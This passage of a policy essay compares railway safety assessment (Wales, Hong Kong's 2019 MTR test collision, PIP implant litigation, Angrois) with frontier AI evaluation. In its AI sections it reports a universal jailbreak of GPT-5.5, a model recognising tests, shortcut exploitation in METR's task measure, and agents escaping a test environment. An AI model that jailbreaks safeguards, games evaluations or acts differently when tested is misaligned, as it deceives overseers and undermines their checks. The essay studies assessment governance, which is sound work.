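RAIB made five recommendations, none of them to the assessor. The assessor, by then part of Ricardo, had already revised its methods to look more systematically for unstated assumptions and for evidence that engineers had met each safety requirement. RAIB said it would otherwise have made a recommendation about this. RAIB also reminded all assessors to find out how thorough another reviewer had been, and which stage of a project they had examined, before accepting their conclusions.

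| Who had to act | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network Rail | Write a compulsory procedure for its role as a client, including how it specifies the assessor's role | Closed by June 2023 |
| Hitachi STS | Review how it designs and checks safety-critical software | Implemented by December 2020 |
| Network Rail | Collect and share lessons from software failures | Closed by March 2024 |
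| Network Rail and Hitachi STS | Preserve the data that investigators need | Closed by June 2023 |
| Hitachi STS | Make sure that the correct speed limits are in place after a restart | Fix in use since May 2022; closed by March 2024 |

These dates come from RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) and from two letters by an official at the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. The first letter (Stewart, 2020) includes Network Rail's early list of ways buying software can go wrong, such as failing to appoint an assessor or giving the assessor a wrong or incomplete remit.

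RAIB's current system counts a recommendation as "closed" if the company has carried it out, carried it out in another way, or declined it with a justification. A reader therefore cannot tell from that word alone whether anything has changed.

The regulator was stricter about evidence than the ISA had been. Hitachi's fix, which keeps the limits in permanent memory as in France, was already in use in May 2022. But the regulator closed the recommendation only after Network Rail sent a closing statement in October 2023 (Stewart, 2024). NCB, the assessor that Network Rail owns, had checked that the new software followed the standards.

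Trains kept running while the problem was unresolved, but with extra checks. At first, staff had to enter every limit by hand after a restart and send a test train through. Later, they restarted a second time and used a separate data logger to confirm that the limits had loaded. They also checked every day that trains were receiving them.

### Three warnings in Hong Kong

In 2015 the Hong Kong railway operator MTR hired a joint venture of Alstom and Thales to replace the signalling on seven lines. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), which regulates railway safety in Hong Kong.

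On the Tsuen Wan Line, three computers could control each section of track. The second took over if the first failed, and the third if both failed. MTR had asked for the third, which the supplier's standard design did not include, because it wanted the line to keep running through almost any breakdown. The third computer copied only some of the others' data, since one bad piece of data might otherwise have disabled all three. It had to rebuild the rest when it took over.

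In July 2017 a programmer's error in a software change stopped the third computer from rebuilding its record of places where two trains might get in each other's way. As a result, it had no record of the crossover at Central station, where trains switch tracks. The design documents did not include the requirement to rebuild this record, so the people who later checked the code did not have that requirement to check it against.

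MTR's ISA was the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Its warnings and MTR's drills overlapped:

- **October 19, 2018:** Arthur D. Little reported that defects in the way the project assured safety could lead to an unsafe incident.
- **February 6, 2019:** It said it did not believe that the system fully met international standards, or that the supplier's way of developing software suited such a complex system. Many hidden safety problems had come to light in the core software after its certification. Arthur D. Little called the likelihood of an unsafe incident unacceptably high.
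- **February 16:** MTR began a series of drills with trains at night.
- **February 19 to 25:** The parties held workshops about the concerns. MTR then postponed the opening by six months. It was the fourth postponement.
- **March 5:** Arthur D. Little repeated its February warning.
- **March 18:** Two trains collided in the ninth drill.

The project responded to the warnings by carrying out extra checks on the software between October and February, but the checks missed the error. A separate software audit, due in February, was late. EMSD thought the audit might have found the error if it had finished on time, though EMSD's consultants thought the audit might still have missed it.

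### The ninth drill

At 2:44 in the morning, MTR was running 34 trains to practise for a rush hour in which the first two computers failed. Of the nine drills, EMSD lists only this one as simulating such a failure. The third computer took over and let one train enter the crossover at 19 km/h while another was passing through at 31 km/h. The driver of the first train pressed the emergency button but could not stop in time. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. Tsang's *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash* reported that the line closed between Admiralty and Central for two days.

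MTR had hired Arthur D. Little to judge whether the system was ready for passengers. A paper for Hong Kong District Councils (2019) describes the ISA as monitoring the whole project, but assessing and approving the system after the tests. The firm's scope did not include whether the system was ready for tests, even with a single train. The firm could therefore call the software unreliable without anyone having to decide what that meant for the drills.

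TPD System Asia, a consultancy that EMSD hired, found further problems with how MTR authorised the tests. The contractor's safety certificates set limits on what the system could do, but people misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission for the drills. MTR also held regular meetings with EMSD but did not pass on the ISA's latest conclusions.

These findings come from EMSD's investigation of a project it was supervising, so EMSD had an interest in showing that nobody had told it. MTR's own inquiry blamed Thales and, as EMSD pointed out, left out the role of MTR's project team. EMSD did at least bring in three outside experts and publish some findings that did not suit it.

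One of those experts, Roderick Smith of Imperial College, gave the best defence of MTR. Smith found that nobody had clearly told MTR that more tests would carry an unacceptable risk, or that it should wait for the next version of the software. The first eight drills had gone well. Arthur D. Little had criticised the way the contractor worked but had not identified the error. The contractor's planned fixes for the new version, due in May, did not include the error either. EMSD saw only a slight chance that the contractor would have found the error by then, and EMSD's experts saw no evidence that the contractor would have.

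Pausing the drills until May would have prevented the March collision, but it might only have delayed a similar one. A narrower condition, requiring a complete simulation of each drill before MTR ran it with trains, would probably have worked better. After the accident, engineers ran the same software through the same situation in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the simulated trains collided too. The District Councils paper reports that the contractor had simulated a switch to the third computer before the drills, but EMSD found that nobody had fully simulated trains on conflicting routes after such a switch. With a complete simulation, MTR's engineers could have found the error before the drill.

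That condition is easier to think of now than it was in 2019. Still, an assessor who doubts how a team writes its software could reasonably ask to see what the software does in each new situation before people ride the trains.

### What Hong Kong changed

MTR widened the ISA's scope to include safety certification for tests with trains. It also promised to set up a safety committee with the contractor to manage such tests and take account of the ISA's opinions. Railway Technology reported that tests of the new signalling on another line, the Tuen Ma Line, resumed only after the contractor had reviewed the system and an assessor appointed by MTR had evaluated it.

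On the Tsuen Wan Line, the government took control of the decision. EMSD announced that MTR could not run test trains again until it had finished the remedial work and EMSD had confirmed that the system was safe. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2021) shows that the ban was still in force two years later, while MTR went on installing hardware and reviewing software. The ban was more useful than a complete halt because it stopped the dangerous activity but let the repair work continue.

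During the repairs, the project replaced the software team, and MTR and the contractor each appointed independent consultants, according to MTR Corporation's *Progress Update on Upgrading Signalling System for Railway Lines* (2021). Tests on the track resumed in mid-2024, and MTR kept the old signalling as a temporary backup for the opening (The Standard's *MTR Tsuen Wan Line new signaling system starts March 15*). The new system opened on March 15, 2026, almost eight years after the original target. Before it opened, every train had run at least 200 km under it (RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15*, 2026). On the first day, some trains stopped slightly out of place, according to RTHK's *Minor issues, but new signalling system runs well* (2026).

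MTR was slow to become more open with the government. In September 2020, 18 months after the collision, it called off the launch of new signalling on its East Rail Line because of a fault that might have sent a train to the wrong station. The South China Morning Post reported that an investigation found staff had not obtained a detailed enough analysis from the contractor, Siemens. MTR then agreed to procedures for informing the government of significant reliability problems and raising important issues early, according to International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*. The delay suggests that a written duty to tell the regulator works better than trusting a company to remember.

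### Who may close a finding about an AI model?

A finding about an AI model can end up much like the one in Wales. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the model's safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported.

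The institute handled this better than the ISA had, because it said publicly that it could not confirm the fix. Customers could at least see that the question was open. But the institute tests models with the developers' agreement, so it could not make OpenAI wait for another test.

Only the assessor who raised a finding should be able to close it. If the developer thinks the assessor is wrong or the risk is worth taking, it should record that as its own decision. Instead of "closed", a register could label findings "fixed and retested", "withdrawn by the assessor" or "accepted by the developer", with an executive's name beside the last. For the most serious findings, a second person at the assessor who has not negotiated with the developer should also approve the closure. A fresh reader of the Cambrian file might have asked whether SNCF had reviewed the finished product.

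The evidence must be about the version that people will use. This is harder to arrange for an AI model than for a railway computer, since a developer may change the safeguards several times while the assessor is still retesting them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes several effects that can make a retest misleading:

- **Less effort.** In the institute's tests of hacking ability, models performed up to 59% better when they could use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) instead of 10 million. A retest with a smaller budget than the original might pass for that reason alone.
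- **A weaker attack.** The institute built a tool that kept reusing its jailbreak across many turns of a conversation. If the retest leaves out such a tool, it may only show that the safeguards stop a less determined attacker.
- **A model that recognises the test.** Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score badly on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo found clear signs that it suspected a test. A model might likewise behave well in a retest because it has recognised it.

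Developers also need a way to challenge findings, because some will be wrong. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. It lowered the figure to about six hours after excluding successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

In its playbook, OpenAI recommends that outside evaluators state which claim they tested, on which version, with what budget and with what checks. An ISA given this information about SNCF's review would probably have noticed the mismatch. But the playbook has no procedure for closing a finding, and no rule on whether an open finding should delay a release.

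### Who should hear about it?

EMSD could have asked MTR about the drills if it had known about the February warning. The simplest remedy is a law requiring the assessor to send any serious finding to the regulator on the same day as to the client. This takes almost no extra effort, and it protects an assessor that worries about losing the client, because the assessor has no choice about reporting.

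The EU comes closest to this for AI. A developer that has signed its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators and explain whether and how their work influenced the decision to go ahead. A developer in MTR's position would therefore find it hard to hide a warning from the regulator. But the developer sends the evaluators' reports itself, and only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, so a strict agreement could keep the most important findings from the AI Office.

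In Illinois, the auditor must explain each departure from the act and recommend improvements, as Levi and colleagues note. But the state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report, through the developer. Because the audit is yearly, officials might hear about an urgent problem months after the auditor found it.

Illinois gives the developer's own staff better channels. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, they can report concerns anonymously, get a monthly update on what the company is doing about them, and use a hotline run by the attorney general. Officers and directors get a summary every quarter. These channels are for "covered employees", a term that probably excludes outside auditors. Legislators could extend the monthly updates and the hotline to auditors without changing much else in the act.

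Publishing findings should wait a little longer than reporting them to a regulator, because a detailed description of a jailbreak would help people use it. When independent evaluators study a model after its release, the EU's code lets the developer delay or block publication for no more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The developer also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

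The same limit would suit pre-release assessments. The assessor could publish at once that a serious finding exists, and add the details after the fix or after 30 business days. METR had weaker terms for its inquiry at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report.

### Should an open finding stop the work?

The AI measures differ from the two railways, and from one another, in what happens after an objection:

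| Arrangement | Who decides that a problem is resolved? | Who hears about it? | What does an open problem stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian lines, before opening | The ISA, for its own findings | Network Rail's panel | The panel could refuse to accept the system |
| Hong Kong drills, 2019 | The ISA, before passenger service; nobody clearly, for tests | MTR and the contractor | The opening, but not the tests |
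| EU code | The developer | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality | Development, use or release, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| Illinois act | No rule | The public and the state, in redacted form | Nothing |
| White House accord | The developer, overseen by a board committee | The board committee | No rule |

The EU's code covers a larger part of a model's life than Arthur D. Little's scope did of the signalling project. A developer may continue developing a model, release it or use it only after determining that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before proceeding. But the developer makes this judgement itself, and an evaluator who disagrees can only rely on the AI Office to read the report in time.

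Rules that start at release would miss some of the danger. The Hong Kong trains collided during a test, and so did OpenAI's agents escape during one when they attacked Hugging Face. An assessor's scope should therefore include whether a model is ready for the next kind of test. A ban on all testing would be a mistake, though, since the ninth drill also revealed an error that every check on paper had missed. It is usually enough to stop the activity that the finding makes unsafe. For three invented findings, this might mean:

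| Finding | Tests | Use inside the company | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has retested the filter against hacking requests since its last update | Continue | Continue, with staff reviewing suspicious requests | Wait for the retest |
| Agents may be able to get out of the test environment | Continue only on computers with no outside connection | Stop agents from running code | Wait for a fix and a retest |
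| The developer has left some failed tests out of its risk report | Continue | Continue | Wait until the assessor has seen the results |

An assessor that reports a serious finding should have to say which current activities ought to stop, and which can continue and on what conditions. Arthur D. Little never had to say this about the drills. If testing is outside the assessor's scope, the assessor should state that alongside the finding, so that the regulator knows there might be nobody checking the tests.

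Giving the assessor the power to stop work would make its advice hard to ignore, but it could also make the assessor more timid. If a developer expected a new model to bring in $20 million a day, a two-week hold would cost it $280 million. A small assessor that depends on the developer for access might grade a finding as less serious to avoid the argument. Developers would also have a stronger reason to look for a lenient assessor. An assessor with an unlimited veto could block a model indefinitely over a finding that turned out to be wrong.

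A short hold would reduce these problems. The assessor could stop a specified activity for up to ten working days, after which a regulator should decide whether it goes ahead, if one has the power, as EMSD had over the Hong Kong tests after the collision. Elsewhere the decision could go to the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for, although its members also answer to the company's shareholders. If the developer goes ahead despite the objection, a named executive should sign the reasons and send them to the regulator that day. Under this rule, an MTR executive would have had to sign the reasons for running the ninth drill, with Arthur D. Little's warning attached.

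Developers and assessors could put most of this into their contracts without waiting for a law. They would also need to agree when temporary conditions end. The extra checks in Wales lasted more than four years, which was tolerable on a railway whose equipment changed slowly. Conditions on an AI model should expire when the developer changes the version they apply to, so that the assessor has to look at the problem again.

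## Who is liable when an assessed system causes harm?

If an assessor closes a finding too easily and people get hurt, the victims will usually sue whoever built or ran the system. They may also sue the assessor, especially if the builder can't pay. Thousands of women sued the assessor of the breast-implant maker PIP after PIP went bankrupt in 2010.

An assessor can be liable in four ways, each with its own rules:

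| Liability to | What usually has to be shown | What often prevents or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The client, under the contract | The assessor did not do the work it promised, or did it carelessly | A cap in the contract, or the client's own deception |
| Injured third parties, for negligence | The assessor owed them a duty of care, was careless, and so caused the injury | Courts may find no duty to strangers, or no proof of cause |
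| The state | The assessor broke the conditions of its accreditation or a law on assessors | Authorities may need the assessor, or not notice |
| The criminal courts | A crime such as fraud or, in some countries, causing death by gross negligence | A high standard of proof |

One mistake can lead to all four, with different results. For instance, a contract between an assessor and a manufacturer may limit what the manufacturer can claim, but it generally does not bind a passenger who never signed it. The declaration that a rail applicant signs on its "sole responsibility" also does not automatically protect a careless assessor from a passenger's lawsuit.

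### Auditors and strangers

Courts have long been reluctant to make financial auditors pay people who were not their clients. In the 1920s the accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of a New York rubber importer that was insolvent. They supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. A company called Ultramares relied on a copy when it lent the importer money, and it lost the money. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let Ultramares sue for negligence, though it could still sue for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

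Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company whose audited accounts showed a profit when it had made a loss. The judges decided that the law required the audit to help shareholders oversee the company's managers, so the auditors owed no duty to people using the accounts to decide whether to buy shares.

Those investors could have made their own inquiries before they lost money. Someone hurt by a machine usually could not have done so, which is why courts are more willing to find a duty of care in cases of injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal let a passenger injured in a light aircraft sue the inspector who had certified it as airworthy. In 1995, however, the House of Lords ruled that a ship classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of a cargo lost at sea, although its surveyor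 had let the damaged ship sail after temporary repairs. The judges thought that shipowners, cargo owners and their insurers already had a workable way of sharing such losses.

### What TÜV Rheinland certified

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and the design of its silicone breast implants. The dates here come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design in March 2004 and May 2009. The design file named NuSil, a brand of medical gel, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with an unapproved gel.

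TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants, and EU rules did not generally require it to. It made 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the other gel. French health inspectors discovered it in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. TÜV Rheinland stresses in its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the criminal courts counted it among the victims of that fraud.

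### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, as Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) recounts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's top court what the medical device rules required. The answer, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), had three main parts:

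- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.
- Its work was meant to protect the people who would use the devices, but national law decided whether a careless notified body had to compensate them.

The third point makes a notified body's position weaker than the auditors' in *Caparo*. The judges in both cases looked at the purpose of the check, but here it was to protect patients. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) notes that the court still left each member state to decide on direct liability, so women with the same implants could get different results in different countries.

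### Why France and Germany disagreed

The German courts rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 and, by the company's account in TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), every other German claim as well. It counted more than 240 decisions in its favour, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, the last of them in September 2023. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. The French cases went back and forth:

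| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court in Toulon | Liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court in Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned; case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, in a separate case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court in Paris | Liable, but only for a limited period |
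| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed; much of the rest sent to Lyon |

Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that TÜV Rheinland had already paid out €5.8 million when the appeal court cleared it in 2015, and that hundreds of women faced having to return their compensation.

The two countries disagreed more about what the auditors should have noticed than about the law. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that the rules on notified bodies protect patients, so a careless notified body could in principle owe patients damages. But the German courts were not persuaded that TÜV Rheinland had seen anything that should have made it suspicious.

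The French judges found such a warning in PIP's purchasing records. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but kept its records for NuSil, the approved gel. Those records showed that it bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of these implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department from November 2004 onwards. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

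The Cour de cassation accepted the appeal judges' view that this was an obvious anomaly. It justified an unannounced visit, which would have caught PIP's staff before they could hide the other gel. The auditors could also have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed and allow for old stock. It also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. These points are reasonable for small discrepancies, but old stock does not easily explain a whole year without purchases.

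In a companion case, the Cour de cassation considered the liability of the French sister company that did much of the auditing as a subcontractor. Its auditors had found large and repeated departures from the approved quality system, including in sterilisation, and had played down their importance. The court held that a subcontractor that plays down such findings is liable too.

The French reasoning could discourage assessors from examining records. The auditors were at fault partly because they had opened the records and missed what was in them. An AI assessor who reads a developer's internal logs might therefore face more risk in court than one who only sends prompts to the model. A law could counter this by listing the records that an assessor must examine, so that choosing not to look would be no defence.

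### How much TÜV Rheinland may have to pay

The 2023 ruling left open how much was owed. The appeal judges in Aix had awarded damages for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this a contradiction and sent the question to Lyon. It also overturned the Paris court's time limit and a Versailles ruling against the claimants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) cites two Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, under which a certifier can be liable.

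In early 2023 the appeal court in Aix awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024 another ruling gave 605 of 1,319 claimants more than €10 million in total, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). TÜV Rheinland set aside €216 million for court cases in 2025, according to its annual report (2026). The report's discussion of the year's results doesn't name the cases, but they probably concern PIP. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) had accepted claims from 13,456 people, who would receive a similar total, about €223 million, at €16,555 each.

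This makes Cardozo's worry about an indeterminate class seem less abstract. About 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. If they all won the same average sum, TÜV Rheinland would owe €6.6 billion, more than seven times its equity of €878 million.

### The Angrois derailment

Criminal law has its own difficulties, as a Spanish rail case shows. On July 24, 2013, a train entered a curve at Angrois, near Santiago de Compostela, at about 200 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. It derailed, killing 80 people and injuring 144. The driver had been on a work-related phone call.

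The line had ETCS, which brakes a train that goes too fast, but its coverage ended before the curve. Renfe, the operator, had also switched off the ETCS equipment on this type of train in June 2012 because faults were causing delays. Adif, which manages the track, had agreed. The older system that remained did not enforce the speed limit at the curve.

In 2024 a court convicted the driver and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former safety director. In January 2026 an appeal court upheld the driver's sentence of two and a half years but acquitted Cortabitarte by two votes to one. Bustos (2026), in *Why has Andrés Cortabitarte (Adif) been acquitted in the Angrois trial?*, set out the majority's reasons:

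- No Spanish or EU rule in 2011 clearly required an extra study of the risk at the curve. Under the norms of the time, Adif could leave that risk to the driver.
- Criminal law requires near-certainty about causes. The prosecution had not proved that a study would have led Adif to install ETCS at the curve and so prevented the accident.
- The judges had to assess the decision by what people knew in 2011, without the benefit of hindsight.

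The dissenting judge, Marta Canales Gantes, argued that European railway standards did require a risk assessment before the line opened and that skipping it left the whole burden on the driver. The acquittal is final because the case began before a 2015 reform that would have allowed an appeal to Spain's Supreme Court.

The certificate at issue was Adif's own. Cortabitarte signed it on December 7, 2011, and the dissenting judge thought he had done so without verifying compliance. Bustos mentions no independent assessor who had certified the protection at the curve. The closest thing was a warning from engineers at Ineco, a state-owned engineering company, against running these trains without ETCS during trials before the line opened. The ruling is therefore only indirect evidence of how a court would treat an assessor.

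The majority's first two reasons would help many defendants in AI cases. Few laws yet require a particular test of a frontier model, and it is rarely near-certain that one more test would have found the flaw and changed the decision to release. Legislators can fix part of this problem by specifying what an assessor must check. Civil courts also require less proof of causation, and Renfe and its insurer still face more than €22 million in compensation.

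### When does extra checking pay?

Suppose an assessor could spend another $1 million on checking a system, which would cut the chance of a serious failure from 1.5% to 1%. A failure would cost the client $600 million and other people $400 million, so the extra checking would prevent $5 million of harm on average and is worth doing.

The assessor's own calculation is different, because it counts only what it could be made to pay:

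*Reduction in the chance of failure × amount the assessor would actually pay > cost of the extra checking*

With a reduction of half a percentage point, the assessor would have to face a bill of more than $200 million before spending the $1 million made financial sense. Suppose a court would hold it responsible for a quarter of all losses:

| Assessor's position | What it would pay after a failure | Average saving from extra checking | Does the checking pay? |
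|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, and enough money to pay | $250 million | $1.25 million | Yes |
| The contract caps the client's claim at $2 million | $102 million | $510,000 | No |
| The same cap, and no duty to strangers | $2 million | $10,000 | No |
| No cap, but only $20 million in assets | $20 million | $100,000 | No |

The figures are invented and leave out lost fees and reputation. They also assume that the victims would win. If the victims had only an even chance of winning, the first saving would fall to $625,000, and the extra checking would no longer pay for itself in that case either.

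Most frontier AI assessors are small, so the last row probably describes them. Removing the cap from their contracts would change little, because an assessor with $20 million can lose at most $20 million, whether a failure costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

### What insurance can do

The EU's rail directive requires a NoBo to have liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability or does the assessments itself, but it sets no minimum amount. The medical device regulation also requires the cover to match the notified body's activities and the risks of the devices it certifies. The AI Act requires its notified bodies to have appropriate insurance, but they do not assess general-purpose models.

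Insurance helps victims most, but it also means that the prospect of a large award may not worry an assessor's managers very much. In 2025 TÜV Rheinland set aside €216 million and recorded €216 million in claims on its insurers, so the two cancelled out in its accounts. Its pre-tax profit rose that year.

An insurer can restore some of the pressure by charging careful assessors less. Suppose the assessor in the example were insured for everything above the first $1 million of any claim. The extra checking would save the assessor only $5,000 on average but would save the insurer nearly $1.25 million. The insurer could take $1.1 million off the premium and both would gain, provided the insurer could tell whether the assessor had done the extra checking.

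Insurance for AI assessors is difficult to price because insurers have no long record of losses from which to calculate a premium. In 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A legislature that required assessors to carry $1 billion in cover might find that nobody sold it. It seems more realistic to require a lower amount, perhaps $25 million to begin with, and to cover larger losses from a fund paid for by developers. American nuclear law works roughly like this, with each reactor operator buying private insurance and all the operators sharing losses above that level.

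### Legal protection for certified developers

California considered encouraging certification by limiting developers' liability. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by their AI if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

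By May 2025 legislators had weakened the bill's protection for certified developers to a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later rebuilt the bill around designating verifiers, and the act that the governor signed on September 9, 2026, offers developers no such protection. LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that the act passed its final votes by 67 to 6 and 39 to 0.

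The shield from lawsuits had a sensible purpose, which was to give developers a strong reason to hire a verifier voluntarily. But immunity would also have made a certificate so valuable that developers would have been more tempted to look for a lenient verifier. It could have left victims with nobody to sue, since the developer would have been immune and a court might have ruled, as in *Caparo*, that the verifier owed victims no duty. The presumption was less drastic, but most of the evidence that could rebut it would be inside the developer's systems.

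Other measures point towards more liability for developers. California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, a defence described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Transformer reported that the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI. Injured people will have to prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. The directive applies to manufacturers, importers and some sellers but not to assessors.

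A compromise would let a certificate count as evidence of care without creating a presumption. A jury could then consider what the assessor had examined, and a narrow certificate would be weak evidence in a case about something outside its scope.

### Legal protection for honest assessors

A developer might also sue an assessor, claiming that a critical report was defamatory or disclosed its secrets. Researchers who test a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use and, in some cases, computer misuse laws. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin an assessor with a few dozen staff. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Developers that sign the EU's code already accept a similar rule against retaliation.

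Legislators should keep this protection separate from immunity for careless work. An assessor who honestly tells a regulator about a suspected danger should be safe from the developer's lawsuit, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. An injured person should still be able to sue an assessor who said it had run a test and hadn't. A law that protected assessors whenever they acted "in good faith" could block both lawsuits, because careless people often act in good faith.

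### The case for and against strict liability

Under strict liability, an assessor would have to pay when a system it had approved caused harm, even if it had done everything properly. One advantage for AI is that victims would not have to prove negligence. To do that, they would have to show what a competent assessor would have done, which is hard with few agreed standards, and they would need confidential documents to show what the assessor did. Another advantage is that strict liability would leave the assessor to decide which checks were worth their cost, which assessors often know better than judges do.

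But the assessor doesn't build the model or decide how people use it, and its fee is small compared with what the developer earns. If one audit could bankrupt a firm however well it did the work, careful firms with assets to protect might leave the business first, leaving behind those with little to lose. Assessors might also refuse the most dangerous models, which need outside checks most, or qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could learn anything from them. The shortage of notified bodies for medical devices shows how disruptive it can be when even some assessors leave.

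Liability for assessors matters most when the manufacturer can't pay. PIP, for example, was bankrupt, while its assessor, TÜV Rheinland, was a large insured group. In frontier AI, the developer is usually rich and the assessor small. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for the developer, which controls the model and can pay far more, although even a developer could not cover the worst catastrophes.

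Assessors should still be liable for carelessness, but existing laws offer ways to limit that liability. Under EU law, investors can claim from a credit rating agency that breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence. Germany caps what an auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary carelessness at €16 million per audit, but removes the cap for gross negligence. An AI law could combine these approaches by capping liability for ordinary carelessness at the amount of compulsory insurance and setting no cap for an assessor who invents results, hides a serious finding or ignores an obvious warning. It should apply the same limits to claims by injured third parties and state that the assessor owes them a duty, so that they do not have to spend a decade establishing whether it does.

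## Which rail rules can carry over to frontier AI?

Rail rules suit machines that change slowly and that engineers have studied for decades. A frontier AI model may be out of date within a year, and people may still be discovering its capabilities after release. Some rail rules depend on conditions that AI lacks, but others, such as the ban on assessing your own work, would make sense in almost any industry.

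### No agreed measure of risk

ETCS has a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour, and a railway can count the hours its trains run. Frontier AI has no comparable figure because a developer can't predict how many people will try to misuse a model, or how skilled they will be.

Developers instead describe the abilities that would worry them. OpenAI rates a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached this level. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about such a case because the definition sets no number for "many" systems.

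AI tests are also better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model's score is still rising when the evaluators reach their spending limit, OpenAI recommends treating the score as a minimum, but a safety case needs an upper limit on what the model can do.

These problems weaken the rail rules that depend on a fixed target, especially SILs and the NoBo's clause-by-clause certificate. In an early post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. The work of an AsBo or an ISA carries over better. A developer can keep a hazard log and write a safety case without an agreed failure rate, and an assessor can look for gaps in both. But the assessor will find it harder to say when the evidence is good enough.

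### How quickly a test can age

AISI builds simulated networks, called "ranges", that a model tries to break into and take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved it before April 2026.

| Reported | Model | Result |
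|---|---|---|
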